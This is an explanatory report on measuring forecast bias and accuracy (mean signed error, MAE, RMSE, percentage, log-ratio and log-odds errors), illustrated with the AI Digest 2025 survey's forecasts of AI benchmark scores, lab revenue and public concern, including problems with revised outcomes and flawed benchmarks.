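# Forecast bias and forecast accuracy across many tasks: signed and absolute errors

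## Signed errors, absolute errors and a worked data set

Suppose a forecaster predicts the scores on two tests and is 10 percentage points too high on the first and 10 points too low on the second. The signed errors are +10 and −10, so their average is 0, which means the predictions did not lean high or low overall. The absolute errors ignore the signs, and their average is 10 points, which is how far off a typical prediction was. Someone who sees only the signed average may well conclude that both predictions were right.

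The same two averages, and a few related measures, can be used wherever people make many forecasts and want to judge them as a whole. The forecasts might be of demand for the products in a warehouse, tomorrow's temperature at several weather stations, or the scores that AI models will reach on a range of tests by the end of a year. Good records of AI forecasts are scarce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, says that many people call AI progress fast but few say exactly how fast, or whether anyone predicted it. One survey of expectations for 2025 asked people for numbers in advance, and its results are few enough to score by hand.

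### The basic measures

A task is one thing that a forecaster predicts and a scorer marks separately, such as the best score any AI model will have reached on a given benchmark by 31 December 2025. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score AI models. A benchmark with hundreds of problems can still be a single task, because the forecast is of one number, the overall score. The outcome is the final value the scorer accepts as what happened. Organisers sometimes revise a value after publishing it.

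Write f for the forecast on a task and y for its outcome. The signed error is

e = f − y

so a forecast of 60% against an outcome of 50% has an error of +10 percentage points. (The percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages: 60% is 10 points above 50%, although it is a fifth larger.) For n tasks with errors e₁ to eₙ, the usual summaries are

mean signed error: ME = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

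mean absolute error: MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

ME keeps the sign of each error. MAE drops the signs before adding, because adding +10 and −10 first would again give 0. RMSE removes the signs by squaring the errors. In the opening example, the squared error on each task is 100, so the mean is also 100. Taking the square root converts squared points back into points and gives an RMSE of 10.

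RMSE equals MAE when all the misses are the same size, as they are there. When the sizes differ, RMSE is larger, because squaring gives big misses more weight. *Understanding the construction and interpretation of forecast evaluation statistics*, a page for university teachers from The Economics Network, illustrates this with two sets of forecasts. The errors in both sets all have the same sign and their absolute values add up to 10 in each set, so the two sets have the same ME and the same MAE. The misses in the first set are fairly similar in size, and its mean squared error is 2.57. In the second set, a single miss of 7 makes up most of the total, and the mean squared error is 7.43. The RMSEs, their square roots, are about 1.6 and 2.7.

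Sources differ on the order of subtraction. Forecast minus outcome has the advantage that a positive error means the forecast was too high. *Mean Absolute Error (MAE)*, a page of definitions from the US weather agency NOAA, uses this order, so a positive bias there means the forecasts were too warm or too wet. Statisticians often use outcome minus forecast instead, because they like to write the data as the model's value plus an error. The Economics Network uses this second order, as does Hyndman in his course slides, *Forecasting in R*. The slides report a mean error (ME) of 21.6 for one set of test data, which means the forecasts were too low by 21.6 on average. A reader who assumed the opposite convention would think they were too high.

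Even a single book can use both sign conventions for error. The textbook chapter *Error measures* defines error as forecast minus demand, but notes that an earlier chapter reverses the order, mostly to make another technique easier to explain. Green and Tashman (2009), in *Percentage Error*, recall an earlier survey in which they asked forecasters which order to use and received good arguments for each. The choice doesn't affect MAE or RMSE, but it changes the sign of ME, so anyone using an ME from another source has to check the definition first. Throughout this report, a positive error means that the forecast was too high.

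### Bias and accuracy

ME is the usual measure of bias, a tendency to miss in one direction. MAE and RMSE measure accuracy, which depends on the size of the misses regardless of direction. Kourentzes, Trapero and Svetunkov (2016), in *Measuring forecasting performance*, say a good forecast should do well on both, and warn that bias and accuracy are not always highly correlated.

*Error measures* gives an example in which a biased forecaster is more accurate than an unbiased one. Demand for a product alternates between 10 and 12 units over ten months. One forecaster predicts 11 every month, which is alternately 1 too high and 1 too low, so the ME is 0 and the MAE is 1. A second forecaster alternates between 9.5 and 11.5, always half a unit too low. This forecaster's ME is −0.5, but the MAE is 0.5, half that of the unbiased forecaster.

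The chapter then changes one month's demand from 10 to 20 and leaves the forecasts unchanged. The zigzag forecasts still have the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but they now have the higher RMSE, about 3.4 against 3.0, because they missed that month by 10.5 units while the flat forecast missed it by 9. Which forecasts are more accurate therefore depends on the measure used.

Why ME can be so uninformative about accuracy is easier to see from a slightly different definition. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group on the checking of weather forecasts, describes bias as the correspondence between the mean forecast and the mean observation, and accuracy as the agreement between the forecast and the truth. The first part agrees with the formula for ME, since the average of the differences is the difference of the averages:

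ME = (mean of the forecasts) − (mean of the outcomes)

The right-hand side does not depend on which forecast belonged to which outcome. Shuffling the outcomes among the tasks would therefore leave ME unchanged, but it would usually change MAE.

The word "bias" also needs care because it suggests a tendency that would show up again on new tasks, and a handful of errors can lean one way by luck. *Error measures* points out that a single error cannot separate a bad method from bad luck. A short list of errors is only somewhat better. ME describes the lean of the forecasts in hand, and a statistical test is needed to judge whether that lean reflects a tendency.

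### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Commentators were then arguing over whether AI progress had begun to stall, and the survey invited people to record their expectations for the coming year. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report 421 respondents after filtering in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the organisers' own account.

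The survey had eleven optional questions. Five were about the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025, and each benchmark had some bearing on whether AI could take over AI research. Four were about whether OpenAI would report its models at a higher level of risk in areas such as cybersecurity. Respondents answered those four with probabilities, which need their own scoring rules. The other two were about company revenue and public opinion. Respondents could also give an 80% range for a numerical forecast.

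AI Digest recruited respondents through X, its newsletter and its own networks rather than drawing a random sample. Several well-known researchers also shared their forecasts, which may have brought in some of their followers. By Epoch AI's analysis, 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The survey's errors therefore reflect a fairly young, self-selected group that expected rapid progress, and they are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general would have predicted.

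*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey with AI Digest, explains that the joint forecast for each question is the median of the respondents' own median predictions. This median combines several people's opinions about one task and can be calculated before the outcome is known. Averaging signed errors combines results across tasks and can only be done once the outcomes are known. The two are easy to confuse because highs offset lows in both. When too-high and too-low opinions about one task combine into a median close to the outcome, the group has made a good forecast of that task. But if the joint forecast is 10 points too high on one task and 10 too low on another, neither forecast is good, even though the signed errors average to zero.

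In the survey, forecasts that were too low and too high offset each other on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems on which the best score in late 2024 was 2%. In December, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a score of around 24%. Binksmith and colleagues note that this score already exceeded the median of the forecasts entered before the announcement. According to Epoch AI, the median of the forecasts entered afterwards was around 10% too high. The median of all the forecasts was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Some of that accuracy is surely due to luck in the mix of early and late respondents. Leaderboard figures from AI Futures Project show that 138 people predicted before the announcement and 275 after it, and a different ratio would probably have moved the median.

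The joint forecast also doesn't represent any individual forecaster's record. The people in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the next, and the number who answered varied from 380 on one benchmark to 317 on revenue. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third on the leaderboard, found that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark, while the joint forecast underestimated most of them.

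### Forecasts, outcomes and errors

Four of the five benchmarks give their scores as a percentage of problems solved:

- SWE-bench Verified tests programming, with 500 problems from real Python projects that a model has to fix by editing the code.
- Cybench tests hacking skills, with 40 exercises from professional security competitions.
- OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.
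- FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, with several hundred problems whose answers a program can check.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |

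Respondents expected too much of AI models on SWE-bench Verified and too little on the other three, though on FrontierMath the shortfall is less than a point. The reasons some of them wrote down partly explain the two errors that stand out, on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found people arguing that companies tune their models for this benchmark in particular, and that scores tend to rise quickly towards the maximum once they start to climb. For Cybench, many expected companies to keep quiet about a high score because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. A forecast of the best published score depends partly on what companies will choose to publish, so it can be wrong even if the forecaster judged the models' abilities correctly.

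The questionnaire may account for some of the 20-point miss on Cybench. It listed 35% as the best score to date. While the survey was running, Binksmith and colleagues did not know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 model at 45%. Respondents who extrapolated from the listed score therefore started 10 points too low.

The fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, can't be included in an average in percentage points. METR, a research group that tests AI models, built it from seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. Each supplies working code and asks for a better version. Cotra explains that a score of 0 stands for the code as supplied and a score of 1 for a strong reference solution, so a model that improves on the reference scores above 1. The median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome 1.13, an error of −0.03. The forecast was close, but multiplying the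 error by 100 would not convert it to percentage points, because a score of 1 does not mean that a model has solved 100% of anything. Using the raw −0.03 in an average with an error of −20 would also be misleading. It would look almost perfect simply because the RE-Bench scale is short; Binksmith and colleagues put the highest possible score at around 2.

The revenue question asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, meaning one month's revenue times twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, an error of −$14.4 billion. The starting figure was also out of date. The survey gave a total of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This difference does not fully explain the error, because many respondents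 expected revenue to double or triple within the year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

The last question asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's monthly poll. The median forecast was 2% and the outcome was 0.625%, an error of +1.375 percentage points. This error has the same unit as those on the four benchmarks, so it can be added to theirs, and it looks small beside the +7.1 on SWE-bench Verified. Yet the forecast of public concern was more than three times the outcome, while the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was less than a tenth above its outcome.

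## Settling the outcomes and putting errors in common units

A scorer has to be sure of the outcomes before comparing these errors, because a mistake in an outcome makes the error calculated from it wrong.

### Revised outcomes

Epoch AI's analysis of the survey originally listed the best OSWorld score of 2025 as 66.3%, so the median forecast of 60% was 6.3 points too low. A later edit changed the score to 72.6%, which doubled the error to 12.6 points. Across the four benchmarks with percentage scores, this change moved the ME from −5.0 to −6.6 points and the MAE from 8.5 to 10.1 points.

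Both averages moved by 1.6 points, the size of the revision divided by four. If the revision had instead raised the SWE-bench Verified outcome by 6.3 points, to 87.2%, the forecast of 88% would have been almost right. The ME would still have fallen, from −6.6 to −8.1, but the MAE would have fallen too, from 10.1 to 8.5. Raising an outcome always lowers ME, but it raises MAE if the outcome moves away from the forecast and lowers MAE if the outcome moves closer.

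The organisers seem to have missed the higher OSWorld figure at first. Simular (2025), which built the winning agent, announced the score of 72.6% on 16 December, two weeks before the deadline. The figure is the developer's own claim, but it fits the survey's rules. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025*, a prediction market that copied the survey's question, counted the best performance "across any method". That wording allows the system described in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), the research paper on Simular's method, which makes several attempts at a task and then selects one. A scorer who counted only single attempts would have used a lower outcome and found a smaller error. Organisers need to write such choices into the rules before anyone knows which choice would make the forecasts look more accurate.

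### Changed tests and missing results

A score can also rise or fall because the test has changed. Greg Burnham, whom Epoch AI quotes, points out that OSWorld's maintainers update it continuously. An update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, they have revised 10% of the instructions since then, and another 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the web. The 24.5% score that respondents saw in late 2024 and the 72.6% score at the end of 2025 therefore come from rather different tests.

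Scorers can mix up versions of a benchmark without noticing. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a blog post that checks the scenario *AI 2027*'s predictions against events, graded a prediction about the original OSWorld using scores on its successor, OSWorld-Verified. After a reader pointed this out, the writer added a note arguing that the two versions are interchangeable. Running the same models on both versions and comparing the scores would test that claim.

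Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR has replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1, and seven of the AI systems in Costa's data have results on both. Costa put the horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, and fitted a straight line relating the two versions. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390.

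At that slope, fourfold growth on the old version corresponds to about 5.3-fold growth on the new one. A correct forecast of fourfold growth on version 1.0 would seem about 25% too low when scored on version 1.1. The correction is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the 5.3 figure runs from 4.1 to 6.9. Costa's paper is a single-author preprint that covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 and uses a hand-picked sample of 62 AI systems. Costa acknowledges that the fitting method treats the old measurements as free of error, and estimates that detecting a slope that differs from 1 by a tenth would take roughly 23 to 31 systems.

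On FrontierMath, the o3 score of about 24% that later respondents saw came from OpenAI's own tests, but the outcome of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI says that its scores are often somewhat lower, and its best figure for o3 is closer to 18.7%. If OpenAI's tests would also have put the end-of-year score about 5 points higher, the forecast of 40% would have been about 6 points below OpenAI's figure. The change of tester may therefore partly explain why the error was only −0.7 points.

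The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 is the average score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. The highest possible score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 across problems, so the two missing ones could change the overall score noticeably. If the model had averaged 0.8 on them, its overall score would have been 1.04, and the forecast of 1.1 would have been slightly too high. If it had averaged 1.5, its overall score would have been 1.24, and the forecast would have been too low by 0.14. In the May 2025 update by Binksmith and colleagues, the best score to date also covered five problems, and they had to read it off a graph. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if tested.

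A scorer can sometimes calculate the largest error that a difference in testing could cause. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 problems in its own runs because they don't run reliably on its computers. Even if a model solved every other problem and failed all 16, the omission would change its score by only 3.2 points. The effect of changing the software that connects a model to the test is harder to bound. After Epoch AI upgraded this software in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher on the same problems.

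One of the survey's questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from medium to high. Respondents gave this a median probability of 40%, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories in April 2025, so the question never got an answer. A question without an outcome has no error, so the scorer should leave it out and say so. Counting it as a "no" would give credit to people who had doubted the models' persuasiveness, even though nobody established whether they were right. Leaving questions out can still distort an average if the outcomes are missing for a reason related to what they would have been. For example, if companies stop reporting a benchmark once their models have nearly mastered it, the missing outcomes will mostly be high, and the scorer will lose cases in which the forecasts were too low.

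### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The only forecast that was too high was 88% on SWE-bench Verified. If faults in the benchmark lowered the score, 88% may still have been a good estimate of what the models could do.

A model's repair counts as correct only if it passes a set of tests that the model can't see. Most of these tests come from the original human repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require a particular way of writing the repair, so they reject other repairs that work. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't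 appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't specify.

About 82 of the full set of 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. There may be more, because the engineers checked only problems that o3 found hard. If no model could solve any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a score of 88% would never have been possible.

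However, models have solved some of them. Across Epoch AI's runs of many different models, 87% of the problems in the set were solved at least once. That is more than the 83.6% that would be possible if all 82 were unsolvable. Epoch AI doubted that faults had capped scores at about 80%, because it estimated at the time that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A later result casts more doubt on a hard limit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a forum discussion from April 2026, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty.

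A model can pass an unfair test if it guesses what the test requires or has seen the answer. The problems come from public software projects, which AI companies also use as training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention, and the model correctly identified the software release that introduced it. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Anthropic disputes that memory explains its own model's high score. *SWE-bench*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation, describes an analysis in which another Claude model estimated how likely it was that each repair came from memory.

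Faulty tests push the score down and memorised answers push it up, so the net effect is hard to judge. A score of 80.9% means the model solved about 405 problems. At one extreme, none of these were among the 82 faulty ones, so the model solved 97% of the other 418, and the forecast of 88% was about 9 points too low as an estimate of performance on sound problems. At the other extreme, the model solved all 82 faulty problems and 77% of the others, so the forecast was about 11 points too high. The second case is much less likely, because the auditors took their sample from problems that an earlier model often failed. Still, if the forecast is read as a statement about programming ability, it is uncertain whether it was too high or too low.

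Passing the tests is also an imperfect sign of ability. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of software projects judged repairs as they normally would and rejected many that had passed the automatic tests. They would have accepted only 68% of the original human repairs, so METR measured the AI models against that figure instead of 100%.

Respondents forecast the best published score, so the outcome remains 80.9% and the error +7.1 points. Replacing that outcome with an estimate of the models' "real" ability would mean scoring respondents on a question they didn't answer. Switching to another benchmark would not have removed the difficulty either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026. By the company's account, the best score on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation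 because its reviewers had found faults in roughly 30% of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Shared and independent faults

How much a fault matters depends on whether it affects all the outcomes in the same direction. Suppose the testers gave every model too little computing time, so all four outcomes were 3 points too low. Correcting them would lower every signed error by 3 points, which would move the ME from −6.6 to −9.6. The MAE would rise by only 1.5 points, to 11.6, because three of the misses would grow and the miss on SWE-bench Verified would shrink. Adding more tasks would not help, since each new outcome would have the same fault.

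Now suppose that the four outcomes are correct and a careless tester adds or subtracts 3 points on each at random. These errors tend to offset each other in the ME, which would typically move by about 1.5 points with four tasks and 0.3 points with a hundred. But they inflate MAE, mainly by enlarging the misses of forecasts that were nearly right. On Cybench, the miss of 20 points becomes either 17 or 23, which still averages 20, while on FrontierMath, the miss of 0.7 points becomes either 2.3 or 3.7, which averages 3. MAE would therefore rise from 10.1 to about 10.7 on average, and adding similar tasks would not bring it back down.

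Shared faults are the greater threat to a claim of bias because they look exactly like a bias in the forecasts. They are likely when many outcomes come from the same source. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 come from METR's time-horizon measurements, which use the same collection of tasks and the same procedures. Costa warns against treating them as 52 independent confirmations. The survey's four benchmarks have different makers but could still share a fault. For example, if companies don't publish some of their best results, every outcome will be too low.

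### Percentage points and percentage errors

Percentage points are the simplest unit for the four benchmarks. Counting failures instead of successes reverses the sign of an error but doesn't change its size. A forecast that models will solve 88% of the problems is also a forecast that they will fail on 12%, and it misses by 7.1 points either way. The drawback is that a miss of a given size counts the same anywhere on the scale. Going from 50% to 57% removes about a seventh of a model's failures, while going from 92% to 99% removes seven-eighths of them.

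Percentage error divides the error by the outcome:

percentage error = 100% × (f − y) / y

The forecast score for SWE-bench Verified was 88% and the actual score was 80.9%, so the forecast was too high by 7.1 percentage points, or 9% of the actual score. The same gap makes the forecast failure rate of 12% too low by 37% of the actual failure rate, which was 19.1%. The table gives both relative errors for each benchmark, along with the error in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a score p.

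| Benchmark | Points | Percentage error, score | Percentage error, failure rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +7.1 | +9% | −37% | +0.55 |
| Cybench | −20 | −24% | +111% | −1.03 |
| OSWorld | −12.6 | −17% | +46% | −0.57 |
| FrontierMath | −0.7 | −2% | +1% | −0.03 |
| Mean signed error | −6.6 | −9% | +30% | −0.27 |
| Mean absolute error | 10.1 | 13% | 49% | 0.54 |

The average percentage error is 13% if the scorer counts successes and 49% if the scorer counts failures, although the forecasts are the same. A scorer could therefore make the respondents look better or worse by choosing which to count. This alone makes percentage error a poor unit for benchmark scores.

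Percentage error suits quantities such as revenue, which people measure only in dollars earned. The revenue forecast of $16 billion was 47% below the outcome of $30.4 billion. But percentage errors become erratic when an outcome is close to zero. The forecast for the Gallup poll was 2% and the outcome was 0.625%, so the error was +220%. If the outcome had been 0.3%, a difference that would hardly matter to the poll's readers, the error would have been +567%. Adding the poll to the four benchmarks would raise their mean absolute percentage error from 13% to 54%, although the poll forecast missed by only about 1.4 percentage points.

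The percentage error is undefined when the outcome is zero. *Error measures* criticises forecasting software that skips such cases, since a forecast of 1,000 is surely worse than one of 100 if demand turns out to be zero.

Percentage errors also treat high and low forecasts unequally. A forecast of a positive quantity can't be more than 100% too low unless the forecast is negative, but it can be any percentage too high. As a result, a person can often reduce their average percentage error by deliberately forecasting low. *Error measures* illustrates this with the roll of a die. The average roll is 3.5, and forecasting 3.5 every time gives a mean absolute percentage error of 71%. Forecasting 2 every time reduces it to 52%, because the percentage error on a roll of 1 is much smaller. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, give a similar example in which outcomes are spread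 evenly between 10 and 50. The natural forecast is 30, but forecasting 22 gives a lower average percentage error.

In a contest that ranked people by percentage error, respondents would benefit from predicting slower revenue growth than they expected. If the contest scored the failure rates of AI models in the same way, they would benefit from predicting fewer failures, and therefore faster progress. Dividing by the forecast, an alternative that Green and Tashman discuss, only reverses the problem. The revenue forecast becomes 90% too low, and now the errors of high forecasts can't exceed 100%.

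A "symmetric" version divides the error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. Swapping the forecast and the outcome then changes only the sign of the error. The revenue error would go from −62% to +62%, whereas the ordinary percentage error would go from −47% to +90%. But equal misses in dollars or units sold still don't count equally. *Error measures* gives the example of an outcome of 10, where a forecast of 9 has a symmetric error of −10.5% and a forecast of 11 has one of +9.5%, so low forecasts are now penalized slightly more. If the outcome is zero, the symmetric error is 200% for every positive forecast. The size of the error also still depends on whether a benchmark score counts successes or failures, and for SWE-bench Verified it is +8% for successes and −46% for failures.

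Davydenko and Fildes say that the symmetric version solves none of the problems with percentage errors. That seems a little harsh, since the symmetric version does produce a number when the outcome is zero, though the number is useless. Another of their objections applies to any collection of large and small quantities. If an analyst improves the forecasts for products that sell in the thousands and worsens those for products that sell in the tens, percentage errors may show a decline in accuracy even though the total error in units has shrunk.

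A weighted version divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the outcomes, which is the same as dividing the MAE by the average outcome. This avoids very small denominators. *Error measures* recommends it for handling zero outcomes, provided that at least one outcome is above zero. It gives 15% for the four benchmarks' success rates and 33% for their failure rates, so the choice between counting successes and failures still affects the result.

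### Log ratios

For quantities that grow by multiplication, the logarithm of the ratio is usually a better choice:

log-ratio error = ln(f / y)

The revenue forecast has an error of ln(16/30.4), or −0.64. If the forecast and the outcome changed places, the error would be +0.64. Converting the error back into a factor shows that the outcome was 1.9 times the forecast. With logarithms to base 2, the error is −0.93, so the forecast was a little less than one doubling too low. The poll forecast was 3.2 times the outcome, so its error in natural logarithms is +1.16.

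Taking logarithms also lets errors by the same factor in opposite directions cancel when averaged. If one forecast is half the outcome and another is twice the outcome, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests that the forecasts were 25% too high, but their logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, average to zero. Davydenko and Fildes make this point about ratios in general and regard logarithms as the only correct way to average them.

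A different measure with a similar name takes the logarithm of the absolute percentage error. It is undefined when a forecast is exactly right, because zero has no logarithm. The log ratio avoids this problem, since a perfect forecast has a ratio of 1 and an error of 0. But it requires both the forecast and the outcome to be above zero, and values very close to zero can still produce very large errors.

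Log ratios don't settle the matter for benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the log-ratio error is +0.08 for successes and −0.46 for failures.

### Log-odds

Log-odds errors combine the two. For a forecast score f and an outcome y, both written as fractions,

log-odds error = ln[f / (1 − f)] − ln[y / (1 − y)]

This equals the log-ratio error for successes minus the log-ratio error for failures. For SWE-bench Verified, that is 0.08 − (−0.46), or +0.55 when calculated from unrounded values. With this measure, counting failures instead of successes changes only the sign of the error, as it does with percentage points.

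A forecast of 88% means 7.3 successes for every failure, and the outcome of 80.9% means 4.2, so the forecast odds were 1.73 times the actual odds. On OSWorld, the forecast of 60% means 1.5 successes for every failure and the outcome of 72.6% means 2.65, so the actual odds were 1.77 times the forecast odds. The two misses are almost equal in size in log-odds, at +0.55 and −0.57, although the OSWorld miss is nearly twice as large in percentage points. The Cybench miss is still by far the largest.

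Whether this comparison is fairer depends on how benchmark scores rise. *Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that predict a model's score from the computing power used to train it. Several of these methods assume an S-shaped curve, in which scores climb slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the top. In the simplest case, every doubling of computing power adds the same amount to the log-odds. If that is roughly right, and two benchmarks respond equally to computing power, then moving from 80.9% to 88% on one takes about the same proportional increase in computing power as moving from 60% to 72.6% on the other, and the two misses deserve about equal weight.

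Costa offers a small piece of evidence for the log-odds scale. He compared six models' scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, which means that the new test lowered all the scores by about the same amount on that scale. The slope was 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the scores, so in those units the new test seems to spread the scores out. The comparison can't show that log-odds are the right scale in general, because it covers only six models and, as Costa notes, MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options.

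On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses will score about 25%, so the real range is 25% to 100%. Some of the methods that Polo and colleagues review include this floor. The scorer should rescale the scores before computing log-odds errors on such a test, so that a score of 40% becomes 20% of the range above guessing. Polo and colleagues also let the shape of the curve differ between benchmarks instead of assuming the standard one, and they report their prediction errors as an ordinary MAE of the scores.

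A ceiling below 100% causes more trouble, and SWE-bench Verified may well have one. If faulty problems limit the highest possible score to 95%, the forecast error measured against that ceiling rises from +0.55 to +0.78. With a ceiling of 90%, roughly where some respondents expected scores to level off, the error would be +1.60, which exceeds the Cybench error. The error in points is 7.1 in every case. The result from Claude Mythos Preview rules out a ceiling as low as 90%, but scorers who settled the survey in January 2026 could not have known that.

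Near 0% and 100%, small differences in score produce large errors in log-odds. Going from 98% to 99% on SWE-bench Verified takes five more solved problems and adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 51% also takes five but adds only 0.04. A couple of faulty tests can therefore determine the result for a benchmark where models score close to 100%. Log-odds are undefined for scores of exactly 0% or 100%.

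The choice of unit doesn't alter the joint forecasts, because they are medians. Converting every answer with the same increasing function keeps the answers in order, so the respondent in the middle stays there. If the joint forecasts were averages, the unit could matter, because averaging the percentages can give a different forecast from averaging their log-odds.

### Which unit suits which task

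Percentage points are defensible when a user cares about the share of problems a model can solve and the scores are mostly in the middle of the scale. They are also unaffected by uncertainty about the ceiling. Log-odds suit comparisons between benchmarks at different stages, such as one where the best score is 40% and one where it is 80%, provided that the floor and ceiling are known well enough. Both units are worth reporting for the survey's four benchmarks. The ME is negative in either unit, so the forecasts were too low on average whichever is used, but the choice of unit affects how much the one forecast that was too high matters.

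Log ratios are the natural unit for revenue, computing power and time horizons, which can double several times within a few years. Percentage errors also work for these quantities when the misses are small, because the two units then nearly agree. A forecast 5% too high has a log-ratio error of 0.049. For misses as large as the one on revenue, a percentage error still describes a single forecast clearly, but it is a poor basis for an average.

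RE-Bench fits none of these units well. Its scores can exceed 1, which rules out log-odds. Its zero depends on the starting code METR supplied, so better starting code would have changed every ratio. One option is to divide the error by the range of possible scores. Epoch AI calculates an average maximum of 1.82 across the seven problems, which makes the error of −0.03 about 1.6% of the range.

Taking logarithms removes the units but doesn't make all the errors comparable. The revenue error of −0.64 and the OSWorld error of −0.57 are close in size, but the first comes from a ratio of dollar amounts and the second from a ratio of odds, and the two misses may not have been equally hard to avoid or equally important. To average all seven numerical questions, a scorer has to divide each error by a baseline forecast's error or convert it into months of progress, and both methods need further assumptions.

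## How misses in opposite directions cancel in an average

Even when errors are in a common unit, their average may hide most of their size. The four survey benchmarks with percentage scores had errors of +7.1, −20, −12.6 and −0.7 points. Their mean absolute error (MAE) is 10.1 points, but their mean error (ME) is −6.55 points because the one forecast that was too high partly offset the three that were too low.

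### Why ME cannot exceed MAE

Let P be the sum of the positive errors and N the total size of the negative ones, so that neither is below zero. Then

ME = (P − N) / n

MAE = (P + N) / n

The difference between two such numbers can't be larger than their sum, so the size of ME, written |ME|, never exceeds MAE. The gap between them is

MAE − |ME| = 2 × (the smaller of P and N) / n

The gap between the mean absolute error and the size of the mean signed error is zero only if P or N is zero, meaning no two errors have opposite signs. In the survey, P is 7.1 and N is 33.3. The 7.1-point miss on SWE-bench Verified cancels 7.1 points of the misses on the other benchmarks, so 14.2 of the 40.4 points of error disappear from the signed total. Dividing 14.2 by the four benchmarks gives the 3.55-point gap between the mean absolute error (10.1) and the size of the mean signed error (6.55).

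MAE therefore limits how large the bias can be, but ME puts no limit on how large the misses can be. The slides by Kourentzes and colleagues include three sets of five errors that each add up to zero:

- −10, 2, 2, 3, 3
- −50, 2, −1, −1, 50
- −3, 3, −2, 2, 0

ME is 0 for every set, while MAE is 4, 20.8 and 2 respectively. Sometimes the errors have to cancel. If a forecaster predicts the market share of every company in an industry, both the forecasts and the outcomes add up to 100%, so ME will be 0 no matter how bad the forecasts are.

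Errors cancel more in the survey's questions on revenue and public opinion than in the benchmarks. The revenue forecast was about half the outcome, a log-ratio error of −0.64, and the forecast of public concern was more than three times the outcome, an error of +1.16. These errors average +0.26, so the forecasts were too high by a factor of 1.3 on average. The average size of the errors is 0.90, a factor of 2.5. The signed average alone could therefore make the forecasts seem more accurate than they were.

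### Dividing up the squared error

The mean squared error splits exactly into a part due to bias and a part due to variation around it. Write each error as the mean error plus a deviation, eᵢ = ME + dᵢ. Squaring gives

eᵢ² = ME² + 2 × ME × dᵢ + dᵢ²

The deviations average to zero, so the middle term vanishes when the scorer averages over the tasks. The average of dᵢ² is the variance of the errors (dividing by n, not n − 1), which leaves

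mean squared error = ME² + variance of the errors

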